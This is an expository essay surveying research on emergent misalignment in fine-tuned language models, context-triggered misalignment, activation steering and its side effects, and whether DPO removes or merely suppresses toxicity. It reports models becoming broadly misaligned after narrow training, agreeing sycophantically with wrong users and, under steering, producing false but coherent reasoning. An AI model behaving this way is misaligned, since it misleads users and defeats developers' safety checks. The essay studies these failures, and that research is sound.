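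The stated purpose works somewhat like quotation marks around a slur, which let a teacher display the word without using it against anyone. Its protection, like theirs, may be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found that it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they surrounded the same questions with remarks about preparing a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases, so the remarks alone did not cause the misalignment. With GPT-4o, though, only 0.3% of the answers to the questions with added remarks were misaligned.

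Nadaf's results are a more serious challenge to the control. In a smaller Alibaba model, Nadaf found misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of good and bad answers, did show the expected difference at the first training step. So apparent intention can have a large effect in some models, but it doesn't reliably determine whether a model ends up safe.

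### Does the model learn a character?

Many explanations start from the idea that a model has learned to imitate many kinds of author from its original training text. Training it on insecure code might then make it more like the kind of author who would write such code, and who also gives bad advice and admires dictators.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, among other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A feature inside the models associated with toxic characters became more active after the training. Some models that reason in writing before they answer described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress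 emergent misalignment* reported that features associated with a helpful assistant became less active.

This doesn't explain why a model would change its whole character instead of just learning to write bad code. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn only the narrow habit, but only if training penalises changes to its other behaviour. General misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable under small disturbances, so training tends to produce it first.

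In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code during training, and removed it afterwards. The model was much less misaligned than one trained without the sentence. They argue that the sentence already accounts for the bad code, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. A control prompt with wording close to that of an effective prompt, but no description of the bad behaviour, gave no protection. This suggests that the meaning of the added context matters, as it seems to in the educational dataset.

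Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's activations (the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). Models merely instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Changing the format of the training data but keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

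These results are evidence against a character that appears equally in every conversation, but they are compatible with one that appears mainly in conversations like the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their findings this second way. And similarity to the training examples alone doesn't obviously explain the educational control, since both datasets consist of requests for code.

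### Harmless opinions and incomplete cleaning

Insecure code is a recognisable kind of harm that a developer could screen for. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) used training data without recognisable harm. It consisted of questions about taste with unpopular answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. Popular preferences, expressed just as forcefully, caused notably less misalignment.

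A reader of Woodruff's post asked whether the model had learned to say evil things or only unpopular ones, since recommending the sale of fake designer handbags is both. If it had learned only to say unpopular things, the result would be less mysterious but not much safer, because a model trained on harmless opinions still gave answers that a developer would want to prevent. The result differs from subliminal learning because the teacher model that wrote the examples was not instructed to be misaligned, and the effect appeared in two unrelated models.

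Conversely, sinister content sometimes does little damage. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with misaligned characters, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written texts did not reliably misalign a model, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. This may be because the answers show the model how an assistant behaves, whereas the stories only describe villains.

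A filter that judges each text by its content would therefore probably make the mistake of keeping Woodruff's examples, which contain nothing obviously harmful, and discarding villain stories that would have done little damage.

Removing most of the bad data may not be enough either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

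Further training on good examples helps more. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to eliminate misalignment in their tests. Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment after 10,000 good examples when they used the code-like format, but the rate was only 0.41%. To find out whether their data is safe, developers should therefore test the trained model as well as screen the data, and some test questions should resemble the training data.

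### How far the comparison with slurs goes

Stojnić and Lepore argue that a slur such as "mudblood" affects people through associations that are not part of its meaning. Subliminal learning is similar in that the lists of numbers affect the student although they contain nothing about wolves. In both cases, checking the claims in a text would not reveal its influence.

But a slur's associations come from a history that many people share, which is why a stranger can use it to hurt Hermione. No shared history or convention connects 412 with wolves, and the lists of numbers have no effect on people or, usually, on a different model. The student also isn't a hearer in the ordinary sense, since training adjusts its weights to make the numbers more probable. So the experiment isn't evidence that the offensiveness of slurs lies outside their meaning.

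Emergent misalignment is closer to Nunberg's account, in which listeners infer from the word "mudblood" whose side the speaker is on. If the character-based explanations are right, a model likewise learns from a text what kind of author would write it. A listener who hears Draco say "mudblood" thinks worse of him, whereas a model trained on his letters may become more like him. Changing every "mudblood" in the letters to "muggle-born" would remove one sign of his character, but the model could still learn it from the other signs.

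## Steering a model's internal activations

Cleaning the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well, so engineers also use activation steering to correct models while they run. A word filter can only catch words like "mudblood". Steering might also stop a model from writing "Muggle-borns are inferior to other wizards", which contains no slur, provided that the model represents the insult separately from everything the engineers want to keep.

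### Making and using a steering vector

The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Run a set of toxic texts through the model and average its activations at one layer.
2. Do the same with a set of harmless texts.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the toxic average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), so toxicity lies entirely along the first number. Engineers often shrink the difference to length 1, which here gives v = (1, 0). They then change each activation h to

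h′ = h + αv.

A positive α makes the output more toxic, and a negative α makes it less toxic. With α = −4, the activation (6, 3) becomes (2, 3). Engineers can also project the direction out, as in the earlier example of deleting moral goodness. This sets the first number to zero and gives (0, 3). For harmless text, adding −4v moves the average activation from (1, 2) to (−3, 2), well beyond the usual range for harmless text, while projecting v out moves it only to (0, 2).

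Both methods assume that toxicity has a direction of its own. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of texts share but keeps every difference between them. If the toxic texts mention muggle-borns more often, v is partly a direction for muggle-borns, and steering away from toxicity also steers the model away from that subject. Matched pairs such as "Hermione is a mudblood" and "Hermione is muggle-born" should reduce this problem. Another problem is that a few tokens dominate the averages, so the vector may capture the wording of the examples more than their theme (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026, *Steering by Influence*).

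*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found a toxicity direction in GPT-2 by training a simple classifier to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Subtracting this direction from the model's last layer lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245 and raised perplexity only from 21.7 to 23.6. The tokens closest to the direction were mostly swear words and sexual insults.

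They also found separate vectors in the model's weights that pointed in roughly the same direction but promoted different words. One promoted swear words, another "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third "shameful" and "coward". Several of these words are thick terms, which are needed to condemn cruelty as well as to insult people.

Steering may change little, as one of Lee and colleagues' examples shows. GPT-2 continued "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. After they subtracted the vector for swear words, the most likely continuation was "work". The sentence is still an insult, although a milder one, and it contains no rude word for a classifier to detect.

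### Entanglement

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure how far a feature lacks a direction of its own. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ|, for all j other than i,

where each v has length 1. They use the absolute value because a cosine of −1 is no better than a cosine of 1. It means that pushing one feature up pushes the other down by the same amount.

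Suppose an engineer pushes a model's activations by 8 along the toxicity direction. A feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the toxicity direction moves by 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, and one with a cosine of 0.43 moves by 8 × 0.43 ≈ 3.4.

The two cosines come from a tiny model that Li and colleagues trained on artificial sequences. Its activations had four numbers but had to represent 12 features, so the features' directions couldn't all be perpendicular. The typical entanglement was about 0.8. For N features in M dimensions, Li and colleagues calculate that the average can't be lower than

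√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)] = √[8 / (11 × 4)] ≈ 0.43.

(Twelve directions in four dimensions can't be spaced evenly enough to reach this limit.) A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards theirs as Li and colleagues added examples of it. If language models behave the same way, filtering out toxic text could leave a model with no clear direction for toxicity, and removing toxicity from its activations would then damage more of what the engineers want to keep.

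### Models that had read toxic text

To test this on a language model, Li and colleagues trained several versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, twice each. They used the same amount of filtered web text for every version and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. These posts made up 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of 5%.

They first checked how well the models represented toxicity. For each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise toxic text from that head's activations alone. Probes on the 25% model were on average about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. The 25% model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which was more useful because steering works best on those heads.

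Li and colleagues then steered the 30 best heads at three strengths. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, which gave the best results. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The prompts in ToxiGen are about minority groups, and those in RealToxicityPrompts tend to provoke toxic text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
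|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 10% model was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic with steering of any strength. Medium and strong steering also damaged its predictions more than the clean model's, so a fair comparison has to compare the models at similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 10% model still does much better, since weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, at a far lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage almost disappears at higher strengths. Medium steering of the 10% model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

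The extra damage fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, which predicts that a push along the toxicity direction should disturb other features less in the 10% model. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny model. In Olmo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which can be high even when a feature's direction overlaps with others.

But the benefit also appears without steering. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10% model scored 27.5. After ordinary training on good examples, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6.

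These results weaken the case for strict filtering. A developer who plans to steer a model or train it further may do better to leave some toxic text in, though the right amount has to be found by experiment. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text. A developer who publishes a model's weights has more reason to filter, because anyone can run the model without the steering, and without it the model trained on 10% 4chan text was the more toxic of the two.

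It is also unclear what the models learned from 4chan. Its posts differ from filtered web pages in slang and subject matter as well as toxicity, so the steering may partly suppress writing that sounds like 4chan, whether or not it is toxic. Perspective scores might not distinguish this from a real drop in toxicity, since Perspective misses much polite hate.

Developers can also keep toxic documents but limit what the model learns from them. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training text contribute most to toxic behaviour and suppresses their effect during training. This reduced explicit and implicit toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training. But a model trained this way may be harder to steer afterwards if it represents toxicity less clearly.

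### An axis for "good" and "true"

Toxicity may overlap with a model's general way of judging things, not just with another topic. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models judge what is good and what is true along one shared axis.

Researchers asked a model from Alibaba whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They recorded its activations just before each answer and calculated the direction along which these varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated with the model's answer at 0.892.

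They then found the corresponding axes for two other tasks: judging whether words such as "gain" and "loss" are positive, and judging whether claims about alphabetical order are correct. Scores for the same words on the original axis and the word axis correlated at 0.964, and the correlation for the alphabet claims was 0.995. They call the shared dimension the valence-assent axis, where valence means how good something seems and assent means accepting a claim.

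Steering along the axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes first. In the general knowledge test, stronger steering towards the wrong answer made this kind of false but coherent reasoning more likely in all eight models. The model could also mislead through its choice of which facts to stress. Asked about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

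Toxic text is mostly negative, so a toxicity vector might overlap with the valence-assent axis. Steering away from toxicity could then make a model more polite but also more likely to agree that muggle-borns are inferior. Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 make the axes look more alike than they are, because they compare the scores of words and claims, not the axes themselves. The axes correlate at only 0.556 and 0.640. To see how both can be true, suppose that true claims have activations near (3, 3) and false claims near (−3, −3). Two axes, (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77), have a cosine of 0.64:

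| | Score on the first axis | Score on the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 3 | 4.2 |
| False claims | −3 | −4.2 |

The scores correlate almost perfectly because both axes separate the same two groups. But a push of 8 along the first axis moves the second score by only about 5.1. The overlap is still large, since two random directions in a model with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero. The directions for "good" and "true" therefore seem to overlap in these models without being the same.

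### Is it an axis of agreement?

In most of these experiments the model was about to give a verdict, such as "support" or "right", so the axis might represent agreement and have little to do with goodness or truth.

The strongest evidence for this is that in seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers about the alphabet better than it predicted the correct ones. Gemma 2, a Google model, got only 51% of these questions right. Its axis perfectly separated the claims it accepted from those it rejected, but separated true claims from false ones much less well. "True" in the description of the axis should therefore mean "accepted by the model". Lu and colleagues largely agree, which is why they use the word "assent". They expect the axis to have little influence on a direct calculation such as 3 + 8.

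The axis seems to combine agreement with a more general positive attitude. Steering along it also changed how the model classified the tone of news headlines, a task where it answered with the arbitrary letters M and N. Steering made the model prefer positive words to negative ones even when the prompt contained no claim to agree with, but had no significant effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana".

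Agreeing also involves other directions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared cases in which a model agreed with a correct user and cases in which it agreed with a user it should have known was wrong, such as one who said that 18 − 12 is 5. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for flattering the user was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along any one of the three directions mostly changed the matching behaviour and had little effect on the other two.

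*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar separation, but one that is harder to explain. Steering sharply reduced agreement with users who were wrong, while agreement with correct statements of hard facts stayed above 70%. Yet the steering direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for both kinds of agreement, which would suggest a larger drop in correct agreement than the steering caused.

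Models may not represent truth along a single line either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 16 models and found that the directions for "true" and "false" weren't opposites. Pushing a model away from treating a claim as true may therefore not be the same as pushing it towards treating the claim as false.

### Evaluation and description inside a model

The valence-assent axis links valence to truth, not to description, so it doesn't support inseparabilists, who think that nobody could learn to pick out cruel acts without grasping what is bad about them. "Filch hurt the first-years" describes the same event whether or not it happened. A model can also accept "Filch was cruel" as true while representing what Filch did as bad. Models easily accept other unpleasant truths, such as that smallpox killed millions of people, which they couldn't do if they didn't distinguish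 "good" from "true" at all.

A more relevant experiment would remove a model's direction for condemnation and then test whether the model can still tell cruel decisions from merely strict ones. If it couldn't, its representation of cruelty would depend on condemnation, but this finding about one network wouldn't establish that the meaning of "cruel" does too.

The existing evidence is about broader categories. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that directions for six kinds of moral concern, including care and sanctity, were distinct but partly overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.26. A separabilist might say that the shared part represents moral approval or disapproval and the rest represents description. But the shared part could instead represent moral subject matter, which a text can discuss without judging anyone.

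*Value Entanglement* provides better evidence that engineers can sometimes separate one kind of evaluation from another. Moral value had distorted some models' ratings of grammar and price, and projecting out the moral direction made those ratings more faithful. Such a separation is easier to imagine than removing the evaluation from the meaning of "cruel".

### Side effects

Engineers can now make steering vectors for personality traits almost automatically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to build a "persona vector" from a plain description of a trait. The procedure compares the model's average activations with and without the trait, then chooses the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Engineers can use the vector to monitor a model for the trait, or subtract it if later training has introduced the trait by accident. Steering at the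 layer with the strongest effect may still change more than the intended trait.

Steering often causes unwanted changes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness, and had another model score the results for 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others (33% to 50% of the pairs tested). The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Much of the pattern reflected a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

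Ong and colleagues also show that entanglement is a limited guide to side effects. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but side effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The best similarity measure they tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The calculation with a push of 8 is correct for the layer where the engineer intervenes, but later layers can amplify, cancel or reverse the change. Modelling how a push travels through the layers worked better. In 68% to 78% of cases, it let Ong and colleagues predict, before any steering, whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

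Steering a model to fix one safety problem may cause another. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that interventions on one kind of safety behaviour routinely affect others, across measures including refusal, bias and hallucination. Ong and colleagues found that a steering vector's cosine similarity to the direction for refusing requests did not help predict its effect on refusals, so a low similarity is not much reassurance that refusals will be unaffected.

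Steering a model away from toxicity can look successful because of side effects. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods using 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The paper's own method, LinEAS, rescales and shifts individual activations, and these changes are trained jointly across layers so that each accounts for the others. Some results for DeepSeek-7B on a difficult set of prompts are below. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing would give about 25%.

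| Method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 18.6% | 8.5 | 48.3% |
| Asking for non-toxic text | 15.7% | 8.5 | 48.2% |
| Difference of averages, middle layer | 19.1% | 8.7 | 44.8% |
| Difference of averages, all layers | 0.3% | Over 1,000 | 23.1% |
| LinEAS | 12.1% | 8.4 | 48.1% |

Adding the difference of averages at every layer almost eliminated toxicity because the model could no longer write sensible text. Adding it only at the middle layer did some damage without reducing toxicity. LinEAS preserved the model's abilities but left about two-thirds of the toxic outputs.

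Checking a few abilities before releasing a steered model may not be enough. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that a steering setting could pass every test chosen to protect a model's abilities and still damage abilities those tests didn't cover.

### Steering compared with instructions

An engineer who wants polite text could ask the model for it instead of steering its activations. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting, on two versions of Gemma 2. They measured how strongly each method made a model express a chosen concept and how much it harmed fluency, knowledge, safety and other qualities. Activation steering could produce a stronger effect than a well-written prompt, but only with more side effects. It also allowed finer adjustment of the strength. When prompts were in a different language from the training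 examples, the intended effect often persisted but the side effects tended to grow.

These tests added a concept, and removing toxicity may work differently. Rodríguez and colleagues found that asking models for non-toxic text helped little and sometimes made the output more toxic. This may be partly because the models, which were small, responded more to the word "toxic" than to the request to avoid it.

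Steering also works better for broad aims than for exact wording. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three levels of precision. For enthusiasm, the first level requires only an enthusiastic answer, the second requires celebratory emphasis and the third requires the word "hooray". With Gemma 2, steering by the difference of averages scored nearly 3 out of 4 at the first level but less than 0.1 at the third. Prompting scored about 3 at every level.

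This is compatible with Dixon and colleagues' view that steering vectors capture wording more than theme, because a vector can reflect the particular words in its examples and still only make a whole family of similar words more probable. For instance, subtracting a toxicity vector might make a model less likely to use slurs in general without reliably making it write "muggle-born" where it would have written "mudblood". An instruction or a rewriting program is a better tool for that substitution.

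### Does training remove toxicity or bypass it?

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the toxic behaviour returns when the steering stops. Training changes the weights but doesn't necessarily remove whatever produced the toxic text.

Lee and colleagues examined GPT-2 before and after DPO on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights had barely changed, and the vectors that promoted swear words were still there. Training had made small adjustments across the layers that kept the model's activations away from the regions where those vectors become active. Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating the vectors.

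Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that Lee and colleagues' explanation was incomplete. In GPT-2 and three newer models, they adjusted only the most toxic neurons to match their activity after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Roughly half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the other half moved towards it. DPO had again changed the weights very little, which supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the ability to write toxic text remains.

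Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove a model's ability to produce toxic text. They trained a small classifier to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones using the model's activations for each token. At the same time, they trained the language model to make the two kinds of activation indistinguishable, while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's. In a small version of GPT-2, toxicity on prompts from their training collection fell to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. The method also resisted attacks that undid other kinds of detoxification, including brief retraining on toxic examples.

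If such erasure were complete, it would conflict with Li and colleagues' recommendation that models represent toxicity clearly so that engineers can find and suppress it. Models with a clear representation are also better at recognising toxic text. A model that processed "mudblood" exactly as it processes "muggle-born" might never insult Hermione, but it couldn't explain to a teacher why Draco's letter was insulting. Sepahvand and colleagues measured general ability by perplexity and by how many words the model's continuations shared with the original text, and neither measure would reveal that loss.
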